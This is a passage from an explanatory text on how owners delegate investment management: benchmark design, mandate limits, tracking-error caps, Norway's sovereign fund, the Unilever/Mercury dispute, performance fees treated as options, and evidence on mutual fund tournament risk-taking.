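The light fee moves the portfolio closer to the owner's ideal whether the outlook is good or poor. The heavy fee does better when the outlook is good and much worse when it is poor, because the benchmark holds the same shares whatever the manager has learned about the outlook. The right fee is therefore larger when owner and manager disagree more about risk, and smaller when the manager knows much more than the owner.

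Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero prove that some fee of this kind is best whenever the owner and the manager differ in relative risk aversion. If they don't differ, a simple share of the portfolio is enough. In the model, the best fee lets some owners realise at least 98% of the value of the manager's information, whereas Admati and Pfleiderer thought that benchmarks could destroy up to half of it. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about risk. But the model leaves out effort, so it does not refute the claim that benchmarks fail to make managers work harder.

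### Using a benchmark to shield the manager from the market

Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2023), in *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?*, defend benchmarks on other grounds. They still assume constant absolute risk aversion but add a private cost to the manager. For instance, lending shares can earn a fund extra income but takes up the manager's time.

Suppose a lending programme would earn the fund $100,000 and take $70,000 worth of the manager's time. A manager who keeps 60% of the fund's return would gain only $60,000 and so would not run the programme, even though it is worth more than it costs. Letting the manager keep 80% would make it worthwhile. But the manager would then also bear 80% of any loss from a market fall, and so would hold fewer shares, which leaves less to lend.

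Subtracting the benchmark's return from the manager's pay avoids this difficulty. The manager still keeps much of what the extra work earns but bears less of the market's ups and downs. In the model, clients therefore choose to include a benchmark if either the extra work is worth its cost or there are enough shares in the market.

The argument holds only if the cost is private and the client cannot tie pay to the portfolio. If the client could reimburse the cost or specify the holdings, the problem would disappear. The assumption about holdings fits an ordinary mutual fund, which publishes them only occasionally, better than it fits Norway's external managers, whose trades NBIM can see every day. But NBIM still cannot tell from a trade how much work went into it.

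The model explains why benchmarks appear in managers' pay better than how much managers earn. Because it pairs each manager with one equally cautious client, the manager's best share of the return is always more than half, whereas the Japanese firm gets 0.6% of assets. Benchmarks are common in managers' pay, though. Kashyap and colleagues cite a study in which about 80% of US mutual funds explicitly based managers' pay on performance against a benchmark.

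### Dividing the money among specialists

These models have one manager for the whole portfolio. Most large owners hire specialists, each with a separate benchmark, which adds another problem. *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management* (van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen, 2006) models a chief investment officer who decides only how to divide money between a bond manager and a share manager. Each manager then chooses among three kinds of asset.

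The managers ignore the links between their portfolios. Suppose low-rated company bonds and the shares of cheap companies both lose value in recessions. The bond manager may reasonably buy a lot of those bonds and the share manager a lot of those shares, leaving the fund with far more exposure to recessions than anyone chose. The officer can take money away from either manager but cannot change what they hold.

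Van Binsbergen and his co-authors estimated from US market data for 1973 to 2004 that delegating in this way costs between 0.5 and 3 percentage points of return a year, depending on the case. They measured the cost as the drop in the guaranteed return that the officer would consider as good as the risky portfolio.

In the simplest case, where expected returns never change, lost diversification accounts for little of this. The loss is only 0.08 points with ideally chosen managers and an officer whose risk aversion is 5, though it can reach 0.8 to 1 point with managers whose appetites for risk are badly suited to the job. The ideal managers need not be as cautious as the officer. The best share manager has a risk aversion of 3.3 and the best bond manager 5.7, whatever the officer's risk aversion.

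These costs have to be weighed against the benefits of specialisation. British specialists in UK shares had a 0.24-point lead in the later decade. A loss of 0.08 points would leave most of that lead, while a loss of 1 point would exceed it. The comparison is rough, partly because managers in the model can bet heavily on falling prices, which many mandates forbid.

A well-designed benchmark can repair the damage. For each manager, van Binsbergen and colleagues derive this rule:

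benchmark = minimum-variance portfolio + [γ/(γ − 1)] × (mix the officer wants − mix the manager would choose without a benchmark)

Every term refers to the assets in that manager's own class, and γ is the manager's risk aversion. Suppose a bond manager with a risk aversion of 5 would put 60% in low-rated company bonds, the officer wants 40%, and the minimum-variance portfolio has 10%. The benchmark weight is then 10% + 1.25 × (40% − 60%), or −15%. A manager measured against that benchmark will choose 40%.

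The officer therefore gets a 40% holding by setting a benchmark that bets against those bonds. In the estimates from market data, the bond manager's benchmark does include a large negative position in low-rated company bonds. Such a benchmark would be hard to explain to a board. If the owner could not hold it, the manager would also no longer be compared with a real alternative, which is what makes a benchmark fair.

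If expected returns stay constant and the officer knows each manager's appetite for risk, the rule removes the whole cost of delegation. Neither manager's benchmark needs to include any of the other's assets. When expected returns change over time, as they probably do, a fixed benchmark removes only part of the cost. The managers adjust to changes that the officer cannot follow. They also look ahead about a year, because owners usually base their pay on that period, while the fund may have obligations decades away. Even when the officer has picked managers with the ideal appetite for risk, a good benchmark lowers the remaining cost by 10% to 30%.

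### When many owners use the same benchmark

An owner choosing a benchmark can reasonably ignore its effect on share prices, but prices change when many owners make the same choice. Suppose 100 pension funds measure their managers against the same Japanese index. Holding shares in the index's companies makes each manager's returns less likely to diverge from the index, so all the managers want more of those shares. If a company is expected to earn $5 a share each year and their buying raises its share price from $50 to $55, buyers get an earnings yield of about 9.1% instead of 10%.

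In the model of Kashyap and colleagues, clients' contracts weaken one another through the share price. Managers still bear the full private cost of their work but earn a lower return on the shares they hold. Each client treats the share price as given and ignores this effect. A planner who took it into account would give managers a smaller share of returns and use benchmarks less. Share prices, managers' holdings and the cost of management would all be lower.

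The effect is clearest when all investment goes through managers. Together the managers then hold every share in the market, whatever the terms of their contracts, so stronger incentives cannot increase their total holding or total extra return. Each client still includes a benchmark in the contract because each takes the market price as fixed, but the planner would not include one.

Some evidence supports the effect on prices. Kashyap and colleagues cite research showing that companies in emerging markets cut their borrowing costs by about 1 percentage point when they issued bonds eligible for major international indexes. Lines found that when markets become volatile and tracking error rises, managers move closer to their benchmarks, buying shares they hold less of than the benchmark and selling those they hold more of, and that these trades lowered their returns. Both findings support the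 claim that benchmarks move money and prices, but neither study tests whether owners would be better off using benchmarks less.

Theorists disagree about how much benchmarking a planner would want. Sockin and Xiaolan, who model managers that pay to gather information, also find that contracts affect one another through prices, but conclude that a planner would want more benchmarking. Kashyap and colleagues report that their main results hold even when managers have better information, so better information alone does not explain the difference.

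If there is too much benchmarking, no single pension fund can fix it. A fund that dropped its benchmark would expose its manager to more market risk while paying almost the same prices for shares. Kashyap and his co-authors consider taxing managers' pay and either subsidizing clients' returns net of that pay or capping the manager's share of returns. The right rates depend on quantities such as managers' private costs, which a government would struggle to observe.

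## Setting limits on what the manager may do

A manager could try to beat even a well-chosen benchmark by borrowing heavily or by putting half the money in one company. Owners therefore add limits, each of which prevents some losses but usually rules out some gains too. The Norwegian figures below come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Risk management*.

| Limit | Example from Norway's fund | Harm it prevents | Opportunity it closes |
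|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | At most 5% of bonds may have a rating below BBB− | Lending too much to borrowers who may default | High interest from risky borrowers who do repay |
| Concentration | At most 10% of the votes in a listed company | A stake too big to sell without moving the price | A larger bet on the manager's best idea |
| Borrowing | At most 5% of shares and bonds | Losses magnified by debt | Larger gains from a sound position |
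| Derivatives | Options sold may reach 2.5% of the fund | Steady income followed by a huge payout | Income from insuring other investors |
| Liquidity | At least 7.5% in the government bonds of five large countries | Selling at a bad price when the owner needs cash | Extra return on assets that are hard to sell |
| Tracking error | 1.25 percentage points | A result far below the benchmark | A result far above it |
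| Exclusions | No companies barred on ethical grounds | Profiting from conduct the owner rejects | Those companies' returns, and some diversification |

An owner needs several limits because each guards against only one way of losing money. The Japanese firm's 4% cap stops any one company from ruining the portfolio, but the firm could still buy shares in 24 makers of car parts and lose heavily when car sales fall. If the mandate allowed borrowing, the firm could borrow $500 million and hold $1 billion of shares. A 30% fall in the shares would then cost the pension fund $300 million, or 60% of the money it had invested.

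Exclusions can be expensive when they affect very large companies. Suppose one company makes up 5% of an index, and the gap between its annual return and that of the other companies has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Leaving it out gives a tracking error of 1.5 percentage points against that index. If the owner also removes the company from the benchmark, as CalPERS does with its exclusions, the manager's measured performance will no longer include the difference from the original index, but the owner still bears it.

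In November 2025, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance replaced its ethical guidelines with temporary ones and appointed a commission to propose a new framework. IPE reports that the finance minister seems to have acted mainly to avoid a forced sale of large holdings in technology companies.

### Why most managers get a narrow mandate

Owners often set limits that seem stricter than these harms require. If the Japanese firm finds a bargain in South Korea, the pension fund would presumably like to own it, but the mandate forbids the purchase. *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008) explains such rules with a model in which a manager's results reveal less about the manager's work when the manager has more freedom.

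In the model, the manager has a home market that is equally likely to rise or fall. The manager can forecast that market more accurately by doing research, which takes effort the employer cannot see. The manager also gets a tip about one outside market without any effort, and the employer does not know which market it is. The manager puts all the money into the home market, the outside market or cash. The employer cannot see the holdings, so the manager's pay can depend only on the fund's return and the home market's return.

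Suppose research raises the accuracy of the home forecast from 60% to 80%, and the outside tip is right 60% of the time. Under a narrow mandate, the manager buys the home market after a good forecast and otherwise holds cash. Research then raises the chance that the fund and the home market rise together by 10 points, from 30% (0.5 × 0.6) to 40% (0.5 × 0.8).

Under a wide mandate, a manager who forecasts a poor home market and has a good outside tip buys the outside market. The fund and the home market can then both rise even though the manager failed to foresee the rise at home. This luck adds 3 points to the probability that both rise if the manager does research (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6) and 6 points if not, because a manager who skips research misses more rises at home. The totals are 43% and 36%, so under this mandate research raises the probability by only 7 points.

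The employer must therefore offer a larger bonus for that outcome and pay it more often. If research costs the manager $7,000 worth of effort and only that outcome earns a bonus, the employer has to offer $70,000 under the narrow mandate and $100,000 under the wide one. The expected cost rises from $28,000 to $43,000. The employer could shift the pay to outcomes that reveal effort more clearly, but the manager in the model dislikes risk and would want extra pay for depending on a single outcome.

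He and Xiong derive the cheapest contract for each kind of mandate. There are six possible outcomes.

| Fund | Home market | Narrow mandate | Wide mandate | Wide mandate when rare large losses are a serious danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Bonus | Bonus | Bonus |
| Flat | Falls | Same bonus | Bonus | Bonus |
| Rises | Falls | Nothing | Largest bonus | Bonus |
| Falls | Falls | Nothing | Nothing | Some pay |
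| Flat | Rises | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Falls | Rises | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the third row, a manager on a narrow mandate earns nothing for making money in a falling market, because that result shows that the manager went outside the home market. By withholding pay, the employer penalises a large tracking error and so enforces a rule that it could not enforce by inspecting the holdings.

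The last column covers assets that usually make a modest gain and occasionally make a large loss. Suppose an asset gains 10% in nine years out of ten and loses 90% in the tenth. Its average return is zero, but a manager who holds it has a 59% chance of five good years in a row. The employer cannot tell those gains from skill, and its harshest penalty when the loss comes is to pay the manager nothing. A manager with a bonus for good results would prefer this asset, which pays off 90% of the time, to a real opportunity that pays off 60% of the time.

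To deter this gamble, the employer pays the manager something even when the fund falls along with its home market. A manager who gambles and loses forfeits that pay. But paying for failure also weakens the manager's reason to do research, so the employer has to raise the other bonuses to compensate, which makes wide mandates even more expensive.

They are then worth their cost only for managers who find research easy, which is how the model represents talent. He and Xiong predict narrower mandates for less able managers and for markets that are hard to analyse. They cite hedge fund managers, who tend to be more talented than mutual fund managers and have more freedom. That fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if clients simply trusted managers with better records.

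An owner that can see the holdings, as NBIM can, will find a ban on outside assets easy to enforce and may still have a reason to impose one. He and Xiong report similar results from an earlier version of the model, in which the employer knew the outside market and could tie pay to its return.

### When money cannot move

Narrow mandates can reduce performance. Jame, cited by He and Xiong, found that US pension funds' trades in shares outside the S&P 500 did better than their trades in shares within it. Jame estimated that limits on tracking error reduced the performance of the funds' trades by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

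The limits also hurt other investors when one market runs short of buyers. Suppose a group of Korean funds must sell quickly and prices there fall 30%, well below what the companies are worth. The Japanese firm may be among the first to notice, but it isn't allowed to buy. The pension fund is allowed to, but its trustees know less about Korean companies, meet once a quarter and would first have to hire someone, so its money would arrive after the sellers had taken their losses.

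He and Xiong suggest that this helps explain several episodes in which cheap assets stayed cheap. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had to sell large holdings of bonds, and too little outside money came in to buy them. Convertible bonds fell similarly in 2005, when investors withdrew from funds that specialised in them. Other economists argue that outsiders stay away because they cannot tell a forced sale from bad news, or because buyers and sellers take time to find each other. The model does not show how much of the delay comes from mandates.

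### Why a cap on tracking error does not cap total risk

An owner might expect a manager with a low tracking error to be a safe one. But tracking error measures only the gap between the portfolio and the benchmark. The portfolio's total risk also depends on whether that gap tends to widen or narrow when the benchmark falls:

σₚ² = σᵦ² + T² + 2ρσᵦT

Here σₚ and σᵦ are the volatilities of the portfolio and the benchmark, T is the tracking error, and ρ is the correlation between the excess return and the benchmark's return. If the benchmark's volatility is 15% and tracking error is at its cap of 4 points, the portfolio's volatility can be anywhere from 11% (ρ = −1) to 19% (ρ = 1).

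Managers have a reason to drift towards the upper end, because the benchmark works like a riskless asset for them. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, proposed that owners also limit total volatility. He showed that the portfolios with a given tracking error form an ellipse on a chart of risk against return. The manager picks the point with the highest return, but the ellipse is rather flat there, so the owner can reduce risk considerably and give up little return.

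In the three-asset example from the discussion of benchmarks, the manager's choice had a tracking error of 4.7 points. The last column gives the best portfolio with the same tracking error and no more total volatility than the benchmark.

| | Benchmark | Limit on tracking error only | Limit on total volatility as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equities | 60% | 81% | 57% |
| Bonds | 40% | 5% | 14% |
| Real estate | 0% | 14% | 30% |
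| Expected return | 3.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Volatility | 9.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Return per unit of total risk | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

(Because of rounding, the last column's weights add up to 101%.)

With only the first limit, the owner gets no more return per unit of risk than from the index. The second limit lowers the return by 0.46 points and leads the manager to diversify into real estate instead of buying more equities. A looser ceiling of 11% would lower the return by only 0.13 points.

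Roll had earlier suggested limiting the portfolio's beta, its tendency to move with the benchmark, according to *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints*. With beta fixed at 1, the correlation ρ is zero, and volatility in the example would be 10.6%. *Reconciling Tracking Error Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Active Portfolio Management* (Lucchetti, Nicolau and colleagues, 2024) combines the tracking-error cap with a cap on value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability. All these remedies rely on estimates of volatility, which can be badly wrong when markets change.

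### Norway's limit of 1.25 percentage points

According to Norges Bank Investment Management, the limit on expected tracking error for Norway's fund means that its return should differ from the benchmark's by more than 1.25 percentage points in only one year out of three. At the fund's size at the end of 2025, a difference of 1.25 percentage points is about NOK 266 billion.

The limit does not determine how bad the third year can be. If excess returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, a fund using the whole limit would miss the benchmark by more than 2.5 points about one year in 22. In *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)*, Døskeland and Sjuve (2025) found that monthly results from 1998 to 2024 included more extreme months than a bell curve would produce (an excess kurtosis of about 17) and that the worst of these were mostly losses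 (a skewness of about −2). Both measures would be zero for a bell curve. They were close to zero from 2021 to 2024, but those 48 months did not include a crisis like 2008.

Norges Bank's board therefore adds a limit on expected shortfall, the average result in the worst 2.5% of cases. Suppose a strategy beats the benchmark by 0.2 points in 24 years out of 25 and trails it by 4.8 points in the remaining year. Its tracking error is 0.98 points, within the ministry's limit, but its expected shortfall is 4.8 points, above the board's limit of 3.75.

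Norges Bank calculates expected tracking error from the last three years of prices, but expected shortfall from data going back to 2007, which include the financial crisis. A rare loss therefore drops out of the first calculation after three years but stays in the second. Other limits need no forecast. One requires at least 60% of the equity portfolio to match the index, and in June 2026 the overlap was 88.3%.

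The fund uses a small part of its main limit. Its expected tracking error was 0.41 points in September 2025 and about 0.3 in June 2026. Norges Bank leaves room because the measure rises with market volatility even if the bank changes nothing. At 0.41 points, the measure could triple before reaching the limit. If the bank normally ran at 1 point, a rise of a little over a quarter would force it to cut its positions, probably when taking risk is most profitable. The measure can also fall without any change in the bank's positions. It was 0.50 points in 2021, and the bank attributes the drop since then mainly to the pandemic dropping out of the three-year window used in the calculation.

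The ministry has changed the limit twice. The limit started at 1.5 points in 1998, and the ministry lowered it to 1 after the financial crisis. Norges Bank asked for 2 points in its *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2014). It also suggested that the ministry consider an absolute measure of risk in the longer term, so that the fund's overall volatility would matter more than its distance from the index. Jorion makes a similar argument, but Norges Bank is the manager whom the limit restrains. IPE reports that the ministry raised the limit to 1.25 points in 2016.

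Property makes the limit on tracking error harder to apply. Since 2017, the benchmark has had no separate allocation to real estate, so when Norges Bank sells shares and bonds to buy an office building, the purchase counts as a deviation. The building has no daily quoted price, so the bank has to model its return. A sudden swing in share prices can push up measured tracking error, and the bank cannot sell part of the building to reduce tracking error. The bank therefore also limits unlisted property by region, sector, debt and business partner.

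When the ministry began a review of the bank's management in 2025, it said that property and unlisted infrastructure had contributed most to recent deviations from the benchmark. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report* says that real assets, including listed property companies, reduced the fund's excess return by 0.39 percentage points a year in 2023–2025, though they made up only about 3.5% of the fund at the end of that period. Norges Bank had concentrated on offices and shops in a few cities, and then more people began to work from home and shop online. It stayed well within its limit on tracking error throughout, because that limit restricts only the size of deviations from the benchmark and doesn't test whether they are good investments.

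Døskeland and Sjuve, whom the Norwegian Ministry of Finance commissioned for the review, concluded that Norges Bank had taken moderate risk, well within the limit. The bank called the limit sufficient for now but thought that more volatile markets might justify a higher one. In March 2026, the ministry agreed that the limit was sufficient and left it at 1.25 points. The bank was using about a quarter to a third of the limit, so raising it would probably have changed little.

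### Unilever's pension fund and Mercury

An owner can also write a limit in terms of results. The British pension fund of Unilever, the consumer goods company, did this in a new agreement with Mercury Asset Management that took effect in 1997. Mondaq's *The Unilever/MAM case*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith, describes the terms. Mercury was to aim for a return 1% a year above the benchmark over periods of at least three years. "In normal circumstances", the return would not be expected to fall more than 3% below the benchmark over any four consecutive quarters.

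PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) reports that the portfolio returned 9.9% in 1997, against 17.8% for the benchmark, and 9.8% in the first quarter of 1998, against 11.2%. Compounded over the fifteen months, the portfolio returned 20.7% and the benchmark 31.0%, a shortfall of 10.3 points, close to the 10.5% that Mondaq reports. Euromoney's *Fund management* calls the 10.5% Mercury's "tracking error", but it is a shortfall, not a standard deviation. The pension fund dismissed Mercury in March 1998 and later sued for £130 million, by which time Merrill Lynch owned Mercury.

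Some press reports described the 3% as a requirement. The pension fund's trustee did not, and Mondaq stresses that the trustee never alleged a guarantee. The trustee argued that Mercury had been negligent and had broken its contractual duty of care by not controlling the risk of a shortfall that large. On this view, the tolerance was evidence of how much risk the client would accept.

A rough calculation shows why that argument was persuasive. Suppose Mercury's excess returns followed a bell curve centred on the target of +1 point. With a tracking error of 2 points, it would fall more than 3 points behind its benchmark about once in 44 years. With a tracking error of 4 points, it would do so about once in six years, which is hard to call abnormal. A manager who took the tolerance seriously would have kept tracking error well below 4 points. Even at 4 points, a shortfall of 7.9 points or more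 would occur only about once in 75 years.

The trustee also pointed to the holdings. The British share portfolio contained between 43 and 63 companies, with more than 75% of the money in 20 of them. Compared with the index, it had a much larger share of its money in general industrial companies and a smaller share in every other sector, especially financial companies. General industrial companies then became the worst-performing sector, and financial companies the best.

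Merrill replied that Unilever knew how Mercury invested and shared the responsibility. According to PLANSPONSOR, Merrill's lawyers said there was no mention of the tolerance in the records of the trustees' meetings. A former trustee testified that the contract was unclear, and the judge suggested that the targets were "nebulous". The pension fund's chief investment officer admitted that she had only glanced at an important performance report. On Merrill's side, the head of risk management conceded that he had once described his statistical tool as "to a degree, built on sand", Just Food reports.

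Much of the dispute arose because the tolerance applied to a result. A manager or an AI agent can check a cap on holdings before each trade, but nobody can know in advance whether the next four quarters will end more than 3% behind the benchmark. The agreement would have been easier to enforce if it had also capped tracking error or the weight of any one sector, though such caps might have ruled out the bold choices clients hired Mercury to make.

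The parties settled in December 2001, during the trial. Merrill paid a reported £70 million and admitted no liability, so the court never ruled on what the tolerance meant. The law firm CMS argues in *Financial services suing fund managers* that investment objectives are targets, not guarantees, and that a client must prove that a competent manager would not have done so badly. Many people expected other pension funds to sue, but CMS knew of only one that had recovered money, the fund of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, which also settled with Mercury out of court.

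## Paying the manager

Limits cap the risk a manager may take, and the fee affects how much of that risk the manager will want to take. Owners can pay a fee based on assets, a one-sided fee that rises with excess return but never falls below a base, or a symmetric fee that rises when the manager beats the benchmark and falls at the same rate when the manager trails it. Here is what the Japanese firm might earn on $500 million under each.

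| Fee | Terms | 3 points behind the benchmark | Level with it | 3 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On assets | 0.6% of assets | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| One-sided | 0.12% of assets, plus 20% of excess return above 1 point | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Symmetric | 0.6% of assets, plus or minus 20% of excess return, within a range of 0% to 1.2% | Nothing | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |

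A fee on assets mainly rewards the firm for keeping the client. Suppose the firm finds a position with a 60% chance of adding 3 points to the return and a 40% chance of subtracting 3 points. The position is worth an average of $3 million to the pension fund but only about $18,000 a year to the firm. If a 3-point loss would raise the firm's chance of being dismissed by 10 percentage points, and the firm expects five more years of fees, the position would cost it an average of $600,000 in lost fees (0.4 × 0.1 × $15 million). Unless success would bring in other clients, the firm is better off not taking the position. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investing with external managers*, a history of the Norwegian fund's first 20 years of hiring outside firms, raises the same concern about fixed fees.

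A one-sided fee gives the firm a reason to take the position, but also a reason to take positions with no expected gain. A symmetric fee removes the second reason by making the firm share the losses. US law requires this symmetry when an advisory firm charges a mutual fund a performance fee, according to Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*. But a risk-averse firm will want a higher base fee or will take smaller positions, as Admati and Pfleiderer predicted.

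### A one-sided fee is an option

A one-sided fee works like a call option on excess return. The manager is paid when excess return ends above a set level and owes nothing when it ends below. Options are worth more when the underlying price varies more, so the fee is worth more when tracking error is higher, even if the manager has no skill.

In 1998, NBIM paid managers 20% of their excess return above a hurdle of 1 percentage point. Suppose a manager's excess return follows a bell curve centred on zero, and ignore any cap on the fee. The expected performance fee, as a percentage of assets, is

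0.2 × [T × φ(h/T) − h × (1 − Φ(h/T))]

where T is the tracking error and h is the hurdle, both in percentage points. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of that point. With a tracking error of 6 points, the expected return above the hurdle is 6 × 0.393 − 1 × 0.434, or about 1.93 points, and a fifth of that is 0.39%.

| Tracking error | Chance of a fee, 12-month period | Expected fee, 12-month period | Chance of a fee, 36-month period | Expected fee per year, 36-month period |
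|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 37% | 0.15% | 28% | 0.06% |
| 6 points | 43% | 0.39% | 39% | 0.19% |

A firm with no skill would raise its expected performance fee on $500 million from about $760,000 to $1.93 million a year by doubling its tracking error. The pension fund would get nothing for the extra money, because the firm's average excess return before fees would still be zero.

The longer period helps because good and bad years partly cancel out before the owner calculates the fee. If one year's excess return is unrelated to the next, the three-year annual average is 1/√3, or 58%, as volatile as a single year's result. That halves the expected fee of an unskilled manager with a tracking error of 6 points, but it does not make the fee a good measure of skill. A manager who adds 1 point a year, with a tracking error of 3 points, has an expected fee of 0.24% on a 12-month period and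 0.14% on a 36-month period. The unskilled manager's expected fee is higher in both cases. An owner who pays a one-sided fee therefore has another reason to cap tracking error.

Under the symmetric fee in the first table, a manager with no skill can expect a fee of 0.6% at any level of tracking error. This depends on both the ceiling and the floor. If the owner removed the 1.2% ceiling but still never charged the manager for a bad year, the expected fee would rise from 0.65% at a tracking error of 3 points to 0.84% at 6 points. The manager would again hold an option that is worth more at higher tracking error.

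### How Norway's fund revised its terms

Norges Bank Investment Management later lengthened its measurement period from 12 months to 36. It also used option pricing to work out what its fee terms were worth to a manager.

Its most expensive mistake was signing a contract in autumn 2008 with no upper limit on the fee. The manager beat its benchmark by 70% in 2008–2009 and was entitled to NOK 530 million. *Norway's auditor slams manager fees as 'reprehensible'* names the firm as Malaysia's Pheim Asset Management and puts the mandate at NOK 3.3 billion, so the fee was about 16% of the money under management. IPE reports that after renegotiating the agreement in autumn 2009, the bank paid the manager about NOK 500 million that year, more than a third of the NOK 1.4 billion it paid all its external managers in performance fees. A later IPE report says the manager claimed NOK 900 million, which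 may have been the amount due before the renegotiation.

Norway's Auditor General called signing a contract with no limit on fees "reprehensible". Hilde Singsaas, a state secretary at the finance ministry, replied that good managers cost money and that high fees showed they had earned the fund far more. On a mandate of NOK 3.3 billion, an excess return of 70% is about NOK 2.3 billion, so the fund kept most of the gain. But the Auditor General objected to the terms, and when the bank signed them it could not have known whether a very large excess return would come from skill or from luck in a volatile market.

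The bank then capped the fees on all its mandates. According to IPE, performance fees on new mandates from August 2011 were limited to $25 million a year. A cap of that size prevents another extreme payment but does little to reduce the ordinary reward for taking risk. Under the 1998 terms, a manager running $500 million would reach the cap only by beating the benchmark by 26 percentage points, which is more than four times a tracking error of 6 points.

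Other parts of the 2011 fee scheme addressed the reward for risk more directly. Norges Bank Investment Management said at the time that the base fee was meant only to cover the manager's costs on the mandate. The fee had averaged around 0.12% of assets in the preceding years, generally far below the market rate. The bank kept it low because it did not want managers to profit without creating value for the bank. Some mandates still carried only a flat fee.

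The bank began to base the performance fee on results since the start of the mandate and to hold back part of what a manager had earned. Suppose a manager of $500 million beats the benchmark by 6 points in the first and third years and trails it by 6 in the second and fourth. With a 12-month period and the 1998 terms, the manager collects $5 million in each good year, or $10 million for an excess return of about zero. If the hurdle is instead 1 point for every year since the start, the manager earns $5 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. By the end of the third year, the total excess return is 6 points against a hurdle of 3, so the total fee due is only $3 million, less than the manager has already received. If the owner had held back half of the first year's fee against later losses, it would have paid out $2.5 million in all.

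Measuring performance from the start also has a drawback. A manager who has fallen 10 points behind has almost no chance of earning a performance fee without taking much more risk, and so may gamble or give up the mandate.

The scheme also charged managers for risk capital, roughly the money needed to absorb possible losses. A simple version of this charge is a hurdle that rises with tracking error. If the hurdle were a third of tracking error, it would be 1 point for a manager with a tracking error of 3 points and 2 points for one with a tracking error of 6. The unskilled manager's expected fee at 6 points would fall from 0.39% to 0.31%, still twice the fee at 3 points. Such a charge must be large to remove the incentive to take more risk, and a large charge also discourages skilled managers.

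The finance ministry's mandate for the bank came to include rules on fees. The Norwegian government (2015) required performance fees to be capped and to leave the fund a major proportion of any positive excess return. The Norwegian government (2017) kept that clause. Norges Bank Investment Management also requires someone at least one reporting level above the employee who negotiated a fee schedule to approve it. It reports that the fund's external managers have beaten the market after costs in 25 of 28 years, but that record does not separate the effect of the fee terms from the effect of the choice of managers.

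### Risk taking late in the year

Most of the evidence on whether managers respond to such incentives comes from US mutual funds, which are pooled funds open to the public. Their companies mostly charge a fee on assets, but investors' behaviour can make that fee work like an option too. Suppose a fund has $1 billion and charges 0.6%. If it finishes the year near the top of the rankings, investors add $300 million and the company gains $1.8 million a year in fees. If it finishes near the bottom, investors withdraw $50 million and the company loses $0.3 million a year. A company whose fund is behind in July therefore has a good reason to gamble. Economists call this competition between funds a tournament.

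Brown, Harlow and Starks tested the idea in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They divided the volatility of each fund's monthly returns in the last part of the year by its volatility in the first part, usually the first seven months. They counted how many funds had both a below-median return in the first part and an above-median ratio. If the two were unrelated, 25% of funds would fall into this group.

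*On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking* (Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, 2001) reports that mid-year losers raised their volatility more than winners did, and that the whole effect came from the second half of the sample. Losers with an above-median rise in volatility made up 22.43% of all funds in 1980–1982 and 31.22% in 1989–1991. Since half of all funds are losers by definition, about 45% of losers had such a rise in the earlier years and about 62% in the later ones.

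Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how inflows of investors' money depended on performance in 1982–1992 and worked out which funds would gain from taking more risk, given their return so far that year. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that changes in risk matched these incentives. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009) write in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* that the funds with a reason to add risk included some well ahead of their peers, which could hope to appear on lists of top performers.

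However, the result depended on how Chevalier and Ellison measured risk. When they used the funds' monthly returns instead of their holdings, the better performers raised risk more, according to Goriaev and colleagues. Holdings seem to be a better guide to managers' intentions, because a fund's returns can become more volatile even when its managers have done nothing.

Later researchers challenged the tournament result itself. Busse applied Brown and colleagues' test to 230 funds from 1985 to 1995. He reproduced their result with monthly returns, but it disappeared with daily returns, which give a much more precise estimate of volatility over a few months.

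Goriaev and colleagues also found a statistical problem. The usual test treats each fund as separate evidence, but many funds own similar shares. If 100 funds hold technology shares that do badly until June and then become volatile, the test counts 100 losing funds that raised their risk, even though all 100 results have the same cause. The researchers simulated fund returns 10,000 times, keeping the correlations between funds but leaving out any tournament behaviour, to see how often chance alone would produce such results. Judged against these simulations, the link between poor returns and rising risk in their sample of 811 funds was significant in only one year out of 19.

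The studies also disagree about when losing managers took extra risk. *Compensation Incentives and Risk Taking Behavior*, a Federal Reserve study of funds from 1976 to 1993, found that they did so early in that period but not later, the opposite of the trend Brown and colleagues reported. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* found extra risk taking before 2000 but not after, and links the change to investors rewarding top funds less disproportionately. Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no extra risk taking by losing managers of global and international share funds.

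*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) offers a different explanation for why losers end the year with more risk than winners. In its model, only the top fund wins a prize, and the leader lowers its risk to protect its position. Suppose all the trailing funds are level at mid-year, and any fund that takes full risk has a return over the rest of the year with a standard deviation of 5 points. The leader's chances of finishing first are then as follows.

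| Leader's advantage | Rivals | Leader takes no further risk | Leader takes full risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 5 points | 10 | 18% | 32% |
| 15 points | 10 | 99% | 90% |

A leader with ten rivals should stop taking risk only when its lead is large, because one of the rivals will probably get lucky. Chen and colleagues tested this with daily data from 1999 to 2022. Leading funds cut their annual volatility by 0.421 percentage points compared with funds in the middle of the rankings at the end of June. A fund that was 10% ahead of the fund at the 80th percentile reduced its volatility by 6.31%.

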